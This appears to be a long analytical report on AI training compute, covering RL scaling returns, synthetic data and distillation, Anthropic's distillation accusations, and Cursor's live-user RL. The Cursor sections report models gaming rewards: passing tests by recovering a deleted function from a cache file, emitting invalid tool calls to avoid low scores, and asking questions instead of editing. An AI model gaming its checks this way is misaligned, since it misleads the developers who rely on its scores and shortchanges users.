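Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most detailed reply to Ord. Epoch AI agrees with him that when a model can solve a task by thinking for longer, this is often cheaper than more RL. It also suggests that Ord may understate the returns to inference, because he mostly leaves out methods such as making many attempts and keeping the best.

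But RL also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference. Epoch AI's example is many of the tasks that METR, a research organisation, uses to measure the length of the jobs AI systems can complete. Inference cannot substitute for RL on those tasks, so a curve for a school mathematics exam cannot show what the RL was worth.

Epoch AI also objects that Ord reads the slopes off a few points. This is a real limit, and all the training curves come from one company, on one kind of exam. Epoch AI's other objection, that the axes on OpenAI's charts have no numbers, is weaker because Ord found a later version of the o1 chart that includes the relative scale and confirms the factor of 100.

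Comparisons of finished models also can't isolate the effect of RL compute. Between o1 and o3, and even more so between o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI may have changed the pretrained model, the training tasks and the RL method as well as the amount of RL. If those changes helped, RL compute contributed less than Ord estimates, and the returns are even worse than he says. If OpenAI spent some of the extra compute on subjects other than mathematics, a mathematics exam understates the returns. Epoch AI says that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into new domains. Ord's estimate is therefore less certain and could be too high or too low.

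The training curves may reflect longer rollouts as well as more updates. Rollouts tend to get longer during RL, as He and colleagues found. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. If accuracy also rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, its slope against compute is half what it would be at constant length, which matches the gap that Ord found. The poor slope would then be partly due to longer rollouts. A developer can limit their length, but this also restricts how long the model learns to think.

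The million-fold figure is the least secure part of the argument because it comes from multiplying uncertain exponents. Ord equates two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute with three of inference compute, and those three with six of RL compute. If the RL slope were two thirds of the inference slope instead of half, three orders of magnitude of inference compute would equal 4.5 of RL compute, or an increase of about 32,000 times. Ord calls the conversion an educated guess.

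Ord's conversion also fits poorly with Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, in which tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's conversion, matching a tripling of pretraining compute would take 27 times as much RL compute. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI was describing the first, easiest gains. It was also comparing only training compute, which leaves out the compute used to generate the longer answers that reasoning models write.

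### Steeper curves and lower ceilings

Ord's slope could improve if developers found better ways to do RL. The largest public test is the work of Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did it at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mainly to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

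R is the share of answers that are correct after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute, and C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. To measure R, the team held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps.

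In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the team fitted the curve to the first half, and it closely matched the second. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also closely matched the results up to 45,000. Based on three repeat runs, the uncertainty in the ceiling was about 0.02.

Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods. The generators keep writing while the trainers update, which reduces idle time. The software skips degenerate groups and permanently drops any problem that the model solves at least 90 per cent of the time. It also stops the model after about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and makes it answer. ScaleRL reached a ceiling of 0.61, higher than the ceilings of the recipes the team took from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax.

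Small details affected the results considerably. In an early comparison, calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because generators and trainers otherwise compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Some recipes that looked better at small budgets fell behind at large ones.

Epoch AI cites these results against Ord because ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's RL chart would close the whole gap with inference and cut the 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. Epoch AI adds that the experiments are much smaller than o1 and o3 and not directly comparable. OpenAI's method may also have been better than GRPO to begin with. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the budget, so its early curves probably understate what it can do now.

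In ScaleRL's formula, B is about 2, so a model makes 20 per cent of its possible gain with compute equal to half of C_mid, 80 per cent with twice C_mid and 99 per cent with ten times C_mid. Most of the improvement therefore comes as compute quadruples from half to twice C_mid, far faster than on Ord's curve, and further compute can add only the remaining 20 per cent. Ord treats his line as the middle of a larger S-curve. If ScaleRL is a guide, that curve could flatten quickly.

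That ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and Khatri and colleagues found ways to raise it. Increasing the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. The mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active weights, overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of its RL compute. Both changes increase the compute needed for each rollout, and the second also requires more pretraining compute. A developer who wants to keep getting gains from RL probably has to scale other things along with it.

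### How many attempts per problem

How a developer divides its rollouts matters too. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, a different team from the one that built the Cantonese model, spent about 120,000 hours of Nvidia H200 time on the question. They count compute in rollouts and split it three ways:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, about 1.6 million rollouts could cover 6,400 updates with eight attempts per problem, or 100 updates with 512 attempts per problem.

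The team varied n from 8 to 2,048 and B_p from 32 to 1,024, within the limits of its hardware. The main experiments used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on two sets of problems, one easy and one hard. The model could already solve the easy problems 30 to 60 per cent of the time and the hard ones at most about 6 per cent of the time.

Making more attempts per problem (n) helped more as the budget grew. A small n gave quick early gains and then levelled off, while a larger n kept improving for longer. On the easy problems, the best n rose to 512, far above the usual 16, and 2,048 attempts did no better. Khatri and colleagues found that 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts made almost no difference when the total batch stayed the same. The two findings are compatible because the larger gains appear outside that range and at high budgets.

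On easy problems, extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 50 per cent to 90, the chance that four attempts are all correct rises from 6 per cent to 66, while the chance that at least one is correct rises only from 94 per cent to nearly 100. On hard problems, extra attempts mainly helped the model find a correct answer. If its chance of success is 1 per cent, all the attempts in a group of 16 fail 85 per cent of the time, which gives no learning signal. With a group of 128, this happens 28 per cent of the time.

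The group size n that gave the best average score was smaller for harder problems. Very large groups used too much compute on problems that the model was nowhere near solving. The model learned more from frequent updates on problems where it sometimes succeeded.

These results make a single RL curve harder to interpret. A developer that trains for longer at a small n will see returns fade early and may blame RL, when a different split of the same rollouts would have done better. But the gains from a better split also run out. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best n was 256, and raising it to 512 led to overfitting. The experiments used models of 4 to 8 billion weights on mathematics, so the particular numbers are unlikely to carry over to a frontier model, but the dependence on the supply of problems probably does.

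### The falling price of long reasoning

Ord also worries that the gains from RL come with a permanent cost, because the model has to write a long chain of reasoning every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27 per cent accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year at the same rate.

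Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips and faster software, and some from training models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Distillation also contributes, because a developer can train a smaller model on a larger model's long reasoning, so that what would be an expense in deployment becomes training data.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that needs 100 times more inference than anyone can afford would become affordable in two to three years. This answers Ord for customers who are content with last year's ability, because they pay less each year, but not for developers that want the best possible result today, who still pay the full price of long reasoning.

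The trend may also make the cheaper models look better than they are, because the falling costs are measured on benchmarks. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well they are trained. The reply doesn't change Ord's estimate of the returns to RL training, since a lower price for long reasoning doesn't make a further tenfold increase in RL any cheaper.

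### Cursor's models as a test

Cursor's Composer 1.5 provides the best public test of Ord's prediction because it uses the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but 20 times more RL. Comparing the two avoids one of the confounding factors in the comparison of o1 with GPT-5. Cursor reports that performance on its internal coding benchmark kept improving as RL increased, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks, and concludes that RL for coding "can be continually scaled with predictable intelligence improvements".

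This is compatible with Ord's rule. At about 15 points for each factor of ten, a 20-fold increase would add some 20 points on a benchmark like AIME, a gain large enough to announce. Using four to five times as many tokens at inference would have the same effect. Composer 1.5 also learned to think for longer on hard problems and to summarise its own work when it ran out of context, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning and changes in method. Cursor measured the improvement on its own benchmark and was selling the model.

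Cursor's later move to a new base model for Composer 2 is more informative than the benchmark. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL, and Khatri and colleagues' result for the larger model suggests the same. If the pretrained model partly limits how well a model can perform after RL, a developer gains more from scaling up both pretraining and RL than from putting all the extra compute into RL.

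Composer 2.5 kept that base and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company had to select and create harder ones during the run. Some tasks failed to teach what they were meant to because the model found ways to pass the tests without doing the work, once by recovering a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Rewards can therefore rise faster than ability, and finding such cases takes staff time and further inference.

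Cursor is working with SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. Ord and Epoch AI both seem to be right that once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't grow another tenfold without a large increase in total compute. Even if all the additional training of Composer 2.5 were RL, its RL would have used less than six times the compute of its pretraining, so Cursor had not yet completed the first of the one or two further tenfold increases that Ord thought possible.

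Ord's broader conclusion, that longer reasoning is the only kind of scaling left, looks weaker. He thought larger pretrained models had stalled as a source of progress, but Cursor is going back to one, and Khatri and colleagues' results give a reason to expect RL to work better on top of it. His figure of 10,000 is best treated as a rough estimate for OpenAI's early methods on mathematics. A better estimate would require a developer to publish scores at fixed numbers of tokens for several amounts of RL compute on one pretrained model. Until one does, forecasts that depend on the returns to RL should allow for a wide range.

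## Synthetic data and distillation

Besides reinforcement-learning rollouts, developers train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. Writing it is the same operation on a chip as writing a rollout, but the text stays useful for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own rollouts, which go out of date as soon as its weights change. A synthetic dataset usually comes from a different model, which writes it once. The developer can store it, train on it several times and use it for several models. If a developer saves one model's successful rollouts and trains another model on them, the rollouts become synthetic data.

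Generating synthetic data takes a smaller share of the compute when the data is reused. Suppose the generating model has g times as many active weights as the model being trained, and the developer trains on each token e times in total across all models that use the dataset. Generation then accounts for g/(g + 3e) of the FLOP. With a single pass, that is 25 per cent if the models are the same size, as in reinforcement learning, 50 per cent if the generating model is three times as large, and about 1 per cent if it has a thirtieth of the weights. As with rollouts, generation usually takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP.

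### Rewriting web text

To make synthetic text for pretraining, a developer usually has a model rewrite selected web documents, for example as questions and answers, tables or tutorials. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a large test of this method. The team had models of different sizes and families rewrite the same kinds of web page, trained new models with 1.2 billion weights on the results, and compared their average benchmark scores.

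Generating the synthetic text with a model of 12 or 27 billion weights, instead of about 1 billion, took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time and lowered the scores in most cases. Variety in the text mattered more than how reliably the model followed instructions. Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 1.7 billion weights, wrote a maths problem with a solution every time it was instructed to, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2, a model of the same size, finished only 68 per cent of its solutions and still produced better training data. Models trained only on rewritten text lost some common-sense ability, so the team mixed in ordinary web text. The best mixtures were 60 to 80 per cent synthetic.

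In *It's All Training* (2026), PleIAs, an AI company, and several universities tried to train a model without any web text. They started from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and had models write a hundred questions about each passage, with reasoning and answers. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, so that the trained model doesn't learn to answer everything confidently. The resulting dataset, SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens. On multiple-choice tests, a model with 600 million weights trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs.

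Models trained on SYNTH learned little beyond the articles it started from. The largest model declined to answer questions about 20 per cent of the subjects in those articles and 67 per cent of subjects outside them. When it did answer, 82 per cent of its checkable claims were correct for subjects in the articles, compared with 62 per cent for other subjects. Rewriting a source helps a model learn more from it, but doesn't add facts that are missing from both the source and the model that rewrites it.

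### Problems with checked solutions

For mathematics and code, a developer can generate problems as well as text and check the answers with software. SYNTH's arithmetic section starts from about 3,000 problem templates. A program changes the numbers in a template and recalculates the solution, which makes the answer reliable, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model writes out the reasoning.

A generated problem also has to be useful. Patel and AJ note that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one reinforcement-learning stage for Qwen 3. Each pair had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and together the pairs had to cover many subjects. Finding such problems means generating many candidates and having a model attempt them repeatedly. If a developer keeps one candidate in ten, it generates ten times the tokens that end up in the dataset,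 and the published size of the dataset doesn't include the discarded candidates.

### Reasoning traces from a stronger model

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The outputs can be plain answers, but since reasoning models arrived, the most valuable have been reasoning traces, the steps a model writes on its way to an answer. Developers train a model on traces before reinforcement learning starts, so that it can already solve some of the problems and there are fewer groups of rollouts in which every one fails.

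PleIAs used distillation in two stages. It first made 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned 133 million tokens of examples. It then trained smaller open models on those examples and had them write the full dataset, about 600 tokens for every token from Gemini. For each reasoning trace, a smaller model received the question, the Wikipedia passage with the answer and a related passage, and worked out reasoning that would lead to the answer.

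The traces helped only a little. When PleIAs retrained the same model without them, its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 42.2 per cent to 41.8, and its accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3 per cent to 22.0. A model with 600 million weights may be too small to benefit much from imitating long reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of what traces do for a frontier model.

### What generation costs

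*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* also presents FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens, and compares its cost with that of REWIRE, an earlier dataset. The last column below shows the FLOP needed to generate the tokens divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same hours.

| Dataset | Writer | Tokens | H100-hours | Tokens per H100-hour | Share of peak speed |
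|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | 486 billion | 14,700 | 33 million | 3% |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 400 billion | 352,000 | 1.1 million | 4% |
| SYNTH | Several, including Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights | 80 billion | 6,145 | 13 million | 9%, if Gemma wrote it all |

For example, generating the text for REWIRE took 2 × 70 billion × 400 billion, or 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, while the chips could have done 1.25 × 10²⁴. The percentages leave out the reading of source documents, so they somewhat understate how busy the chips were. All three still fall within the 1 to 10 per cent range that Denain and Wu's appendix uses for reinforcement learning, which suggests that the low figure is fair for bulk generation too.

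PleIAs's own accounts of the computing used for SYNTH are unusually complete. They record 16,044 GPU-hours for the whole project, including experiments, of which generation took 10,804, or 67 per cent. Most of the computing was therefore inference, although none of it served customers. FinePhrase's comparison gives SYNTH only about 4,000 hours, so published figures for the same dataset can differ by more than half.

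The amount of generation compute assigned to one model depends on how many models share the dataset. PleIAs trained four, so it assigns 1,536 GPU-hours, a quarter of the final generation run, to the model with 600 million weights. Pretraining that model took 843 GPU-hours, so generation is 65 per cent of its total. That share would have been 88 per cent if PleIAs had trained only that model, and about 27 per cent if it had trained 20.

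The share also falls as the trained model gets larger, because training then takes more compute while generating the text takes the same amount. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the whole synthetic-data pipeline took 26.7 per cent of the GPU-hours for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2 per cent for one with 1.1 billion.

#### An estimate for Trinity Large

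Trinity Large is an open model from the American company Arcee AI, with 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, say that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for it, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion of text in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. These were part of a 20-trillion-token mix, of which Arcee trained on 17 trillion. In their account of the data, they don't name the model that generated the text or say how much compute it used.

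If DatologyAI generated its 8 trillion tokens at FinePhrase's rate of 33.1 million tokens per H100-hour, it would have used about 242,000 H100-hours. For comparison, Lockwood, in notes on the training run, puts pretraining at 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or about 1.6 million chip-hours.

| Assumed writing speed | H100-hours for 8 trillion tokens | Writing as a share of writing and pretraining hours |
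|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 242,000 | 13% |
| SYNTH | 615,000 | 27% |
| REWIRE | 7.0 million | 81% |

The 7 million hours in the last row are unlikely. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range that Denain and Wu assume, that much time would cost $11 million to $21 million, while Lockwood says that four models over six months cost $20 million in total, including salaries. DatologyAI also based its method on its earlier work, BeyondWeb, which found diminishing returns from writers with more than about 3 billion weights. DatologyAI says that its clusters peaked at 2,048 H100s, enough to finish the job in five days at FinePhrase's rate or 13 days at SYNTH's, which are among the lower estimates.

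Generating the synthetic text therefore probably took between an eighth and a quarter of the chip-hours. Its share of spending would be lower, because an hour on a B300 costs more than one on an H100. Its share of FLOP is lower still. A model with 3 billion weights would need 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to generate 8 trillion tokens, against 1.3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining, or less than 4 per cent of the total.

Rewriting web text probably takes a small share of a frontier developer's compute. If the new model has 100 billion active weights and the model doing the rewriting has 3 billion, generating every training token takes 1 per cent of the FLOP used in training and perhaps 6 per cent of the chip time. Traces from a large model take much more compute per token, and no frontier developer has said how many it generates. Denain and Wu count synthetic data as development work outside final training runs, but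 they have no separate figure for it.

### Branwen's claim about o1

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in January 2025 that a reasoning model such as o1 exists in large part to supply training data for its successor, not to serve customers (quoted in Willison, 2025). If o1 solves a problem after long reasoning and several dead ends, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train o3 on the clean solution. The new model then reaches the same answer more directly and can use long reasoning for harder problems.

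Branwen compared this with AlphaZero, whose compute-intensive searches found better moves than the network could find alone, so training on those moves made the next network stronger. On this view, a developer might do best to keep its strongest model private, use it mainly to train smaller models, and sell those.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *It's All Training* reports that many of them now build internal datasets from their best models' outputs and add them to pretraining. Patel and AJ write that at least one company generates synthetic data for reinforcement learning on idle serving chips. But training a cheaper version of a model differs from training its successor, and OpenAI has not published how much of o3's training data came from o1.

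The method also needs a way to tell good solutions from bad ones. A program can check who won a chess game or whether a numerical answer is right, but nothing comparable exists for most writing or strategy. Even a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. Patel and AJ think o3 often makes things up because its training rewarded right answers regardless of how the model reached them. A developer that keeps every solution with the right answer would pass the same habits on to the next model.

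The claim looks wrong as a description of where computing goes. Generating a trillion tokens of reasoning from a model with 100 billion active weights would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1.1 million H100-hours at 5 per cent of peak speed. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that costs $1.7 million to $3.4 million. If the developer kept only one attempt in ten, the cost would rise to $17 million to $34 million, still less than half a per cent of the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on development compute in 2025. OpenAI used about half of its compute that year to serve its products, and the reasoning model's main use, measured in chips, was answering users.

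Branwen could still be right about where the value lies. PleIAs needed only 133 million tokens from Gemini to set up the generation of 80 billion, so a strong model can shape a successor by generating relatively few tokens. Its contribution is therefore hard to see in any estimate based on compute.

### MiniMax and Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

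| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |

According to Anthropic, the developers wanted either answers to train on directly or tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, much as PleIAs had its models do with Wikipedia. Other prompts had Claude score answers against a list of criteria for another company's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

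The figures and the attribution come from Anthropic, which says it traced the accounts with high confidence through internet addresses, payment and request records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic sells a competing product and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to present the episode as serious. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method. PleIAs's use of Gemini was technically similar, though on a far smaller scale.

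The exchanges probably took little compute. Anthropic doesn't say how long they were, but if each contained 5,000 tokens of output, MiniMax collected 65 billion tokens. If Claude has 100 billion active weights, generating them took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 73,000 H100-hours at 5 per cent of peak, which would cost Anthropic $110,000 to $220,000. At $25 per million output tokens, the price that DatologyAI quotes for Claude Opus 4.6, they would sell for about $1.6 million. Long coding sessions could raise these numbers several times, because Claude also has to read the code. MiniMax spent $141 million on development compute in the year to September 2025, according to Denain and Wu.

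#### Whose capability spending?

Anthropic's computers generated the tokens, and if MiniMax paid for them, Anthropic would normally book the expense of generating them as a cost of revenue. MiniMax used the same tokens for training. An outsider would therefore classify the compute as customer use or as development depending on which company they looked at.

The case for crediting the compute to MiniMax is that MiniMax chose the prompts, collected the answers and used them to improve its own models, while Anthropic's models gained nothing. If MiniMax had rented chips and run an open model to generate the same tokens, everyone would count that as MiniMax's development compute, and the tokens served the same purpose when they came through Anthropic's service.

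The tokens were valuable only because Anthropic had already spent heavily on building Claude, so MiniMax's budget understates what it takes to reach its level of ability from scratch. Anthropic makes a similar argument about export controls. It says that observers see Chinese developers advance quickly on few chips and conclude that the controls don't work, when part of the progress came from American models. Denain and Wu looked for signs of the same effect. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's development compute, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, as one would expect if MiniMax could skip experiments that others had already done. But the evidence that catching up takes less compute is thin, because MiniMax's figure falls to about 12 per cent without its video model, and the figure for Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is 12.3 per cent, close to OpenAI's.

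These arguments concern two separate costs. The compute used to answer MiniMax's prompts counts as MiniMax's capability spending because its purpose was to improve MiniMax's models. The cost of developing Claude counts as Anthropic's, since Anthropic paid it once and for its own reasons. Dividing that cost among everyone who later trained on Claude's outputs would make the total harder to interpret but no more accurate. A forecaster who adds MiniMax's development spending to all of Anthropic's compute will count the exchanges twice unless they first subtract them from Anthropic's serving compute.

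The exchanges matter less for forecasting the frontier. They helped MiniMax catch up, but Claude was still the best model involved. They would count towards frontier progress only if MiniMax used them to build something better than Claude, or if pressure from cheap imitators changed how much Anthropic spends on its next model.

In practice, outsiders cannot make the correction. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests for training data with ordinary customer traffic to avoid detection. Other companies buy answers openly and train on them. So some of the compute that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google record as serving is development work for somebody else, and even the company running the chips may not know how much.

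## Customer and staff use that feeds the next model

A developer can also train on its own customers' reactions. If a programmer rejects a suggested line of code and the developer trains on the rejection, the tokens in that suggestion serve first as a product and then as training data. Similarly, the developer's staff use the current model to write the code and run the experiments behind the next one. In both cases, the company that pays for the tokens also benefits from them, whereas distillation by outsiders passes the benefit to someone else.

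### Cursor's reinforcement learning on live users

Cursor has described training on customer traffic in unusual detail. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) says in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model runs every time a user types or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

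The user's response supplies the reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. Training therefore pushes the model to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to please. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

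Each suggestion is in effect a very short rollout that a customer scores without pay. Like other rollouts, they go out of date once the weights change, so Cursor has to release the new version to customers before it can collect the next batch. In September 2025 that took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users didn't want.

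In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, in March 2026. They argue that a model developer can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so training on real users removes a source of error. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into rewards and calculates new weights. The company then tests the new version on its benchmarks and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

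Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the new version and others the old one. Composer's edits survived in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated environments, so live training looks more like a finishing step than a replacement for simulation.

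Training on live traffic adds little compute, because the tokens have already been generated to serve customers. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active weights, a billion tokens took about 46 chip-days to generate and 23 to train on. Only the 23 chip-days of training are extra here. At a billion tokens per five-hour cycle, the updates would occupy about 110 chips around the clock, and at five billion about 550. Composer's size and the number of tokens in each update are not public, and some of the billions of tokens that Cursor collects may be code that Composer read and didn't write, so the real figure could be well below this.

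Training on live users also creates new ways for training to go wrong. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session could not earn a bad score. Composer also began to ask more and more clarifying questions and make fewer edits, because the reward never penalised code it hadn't written. Cursor caught this second problem only by monitoring how often the model edited code. Both problems came from how Cursor converted users' behaviour into a score, although Jackson and colleagues plausibly argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark.

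### Why other developers can use less of their traffic

Coding gives an unusually clear signal because an edit either stays in the code or doesn't, and Cursor usually finds out within an hour. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress. The signal from ordinary chat is less clear. Someone who stops replying may have got what they needed or given up, and someone who replies warmly may have received flattery or a wrong answer. Longer tasks could eventually help, because a user who returns after several hours judges a finished piece of work, but such judgements come less often.

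A developer also needs its users' agreement to train on their conversations, and those who refuse or delete their history drop out of the data. Limits on how long the developer may keep conversations matter less in a five-hour cycle than when it wants to reuse last year's traffic on a new base model or match an answer with a result that arrives months later. Business contracts commonly bar the provider from training on the customer's data. That probably removes much of the most useful material, since companies are the customers most likely to give agents long tasks with checkable results.

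Labs are unlikely to be short of conversations to train on, but conversations with a trustworthy score are scarce. OpenAI says its products have more than a billion weekly users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. If only one in a hundred agreed to training, that would still be ten million people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what share of its traffic it may train on or does train on. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers used fixed datasets or paid people to label answers, and updated their models every few months. This is a competitor's description, and it may be out of date.

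### Researchers running their own models

Staff use is growing much faster. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the median researcher used more than $600 of coding-agent tokens a day in mid-August, valued at customer list prices rather than at OpenAI's own cost. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, extends the series to October.

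| Period | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2026 | About $150 to $165 | Not given | Willison (2026), reading OpenAI's chart |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | OpenAI |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) |
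| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | OpenAI |

At the start of October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that this use had recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate comes from a fitted curve whose growth rate can change at a break point, so it describes only the latest period, not the whole year. Later figures partly support this. The median quadrupled in about two months after mid-August, but rose only 62 per cent from September to October, a doubling time of about six weeks, though the heaviest users doubled their spending over the same month.

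Willison guesses that the steep climb began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, so part of the rise may have been a single jump. Moving to a model with a higher price per token would raise spending even if the amount of work stayed the same. In mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's second report. If the two figures are comparable, running time nearly doubled while median spending quadrupled.

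In October half of the researchers used at least $2,400 a day and a tenth used at least $23,000, so the average was at least $3,260. If there were 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, and a token cost OpenAI a third of its list price, their use would cost at least $270 million a year. That is about 3 per cent of the $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on development compute in 2025. The headcount and the cost ratio are guesses, and three times as many researchers would make it 9 per cent. Five more doublings would bring even the lower estimate to about the whole 2025 budget, so the monthly rate of growth can't last long.

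Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each wrote 50 tokens a second without a pause, on a model with 100 billion active weights, they would together need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or about 6,000 H100s running at 5 per cent of peak. Agents spend much of their time waiting for software to run, which lowers the figure, but they also have to read long files, which raises it. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

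Another of Anthropic's figures puts a loose upper limit on the share of its AI research and development compute that AI drove. In one week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of all this compute and about 12 per cent of the AI-driven part. If the AI-driven part belongs to the total, it can't be more than about half of it, since 12 per cent of anything larger would exceed the 6 per cent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, so the limit is approximate. The AI-driven part may include the experiments that agents start as well as the tokens they write. An agent can launch a training run with a few hundred tokens, and the run can then use far more compute than the agent does.

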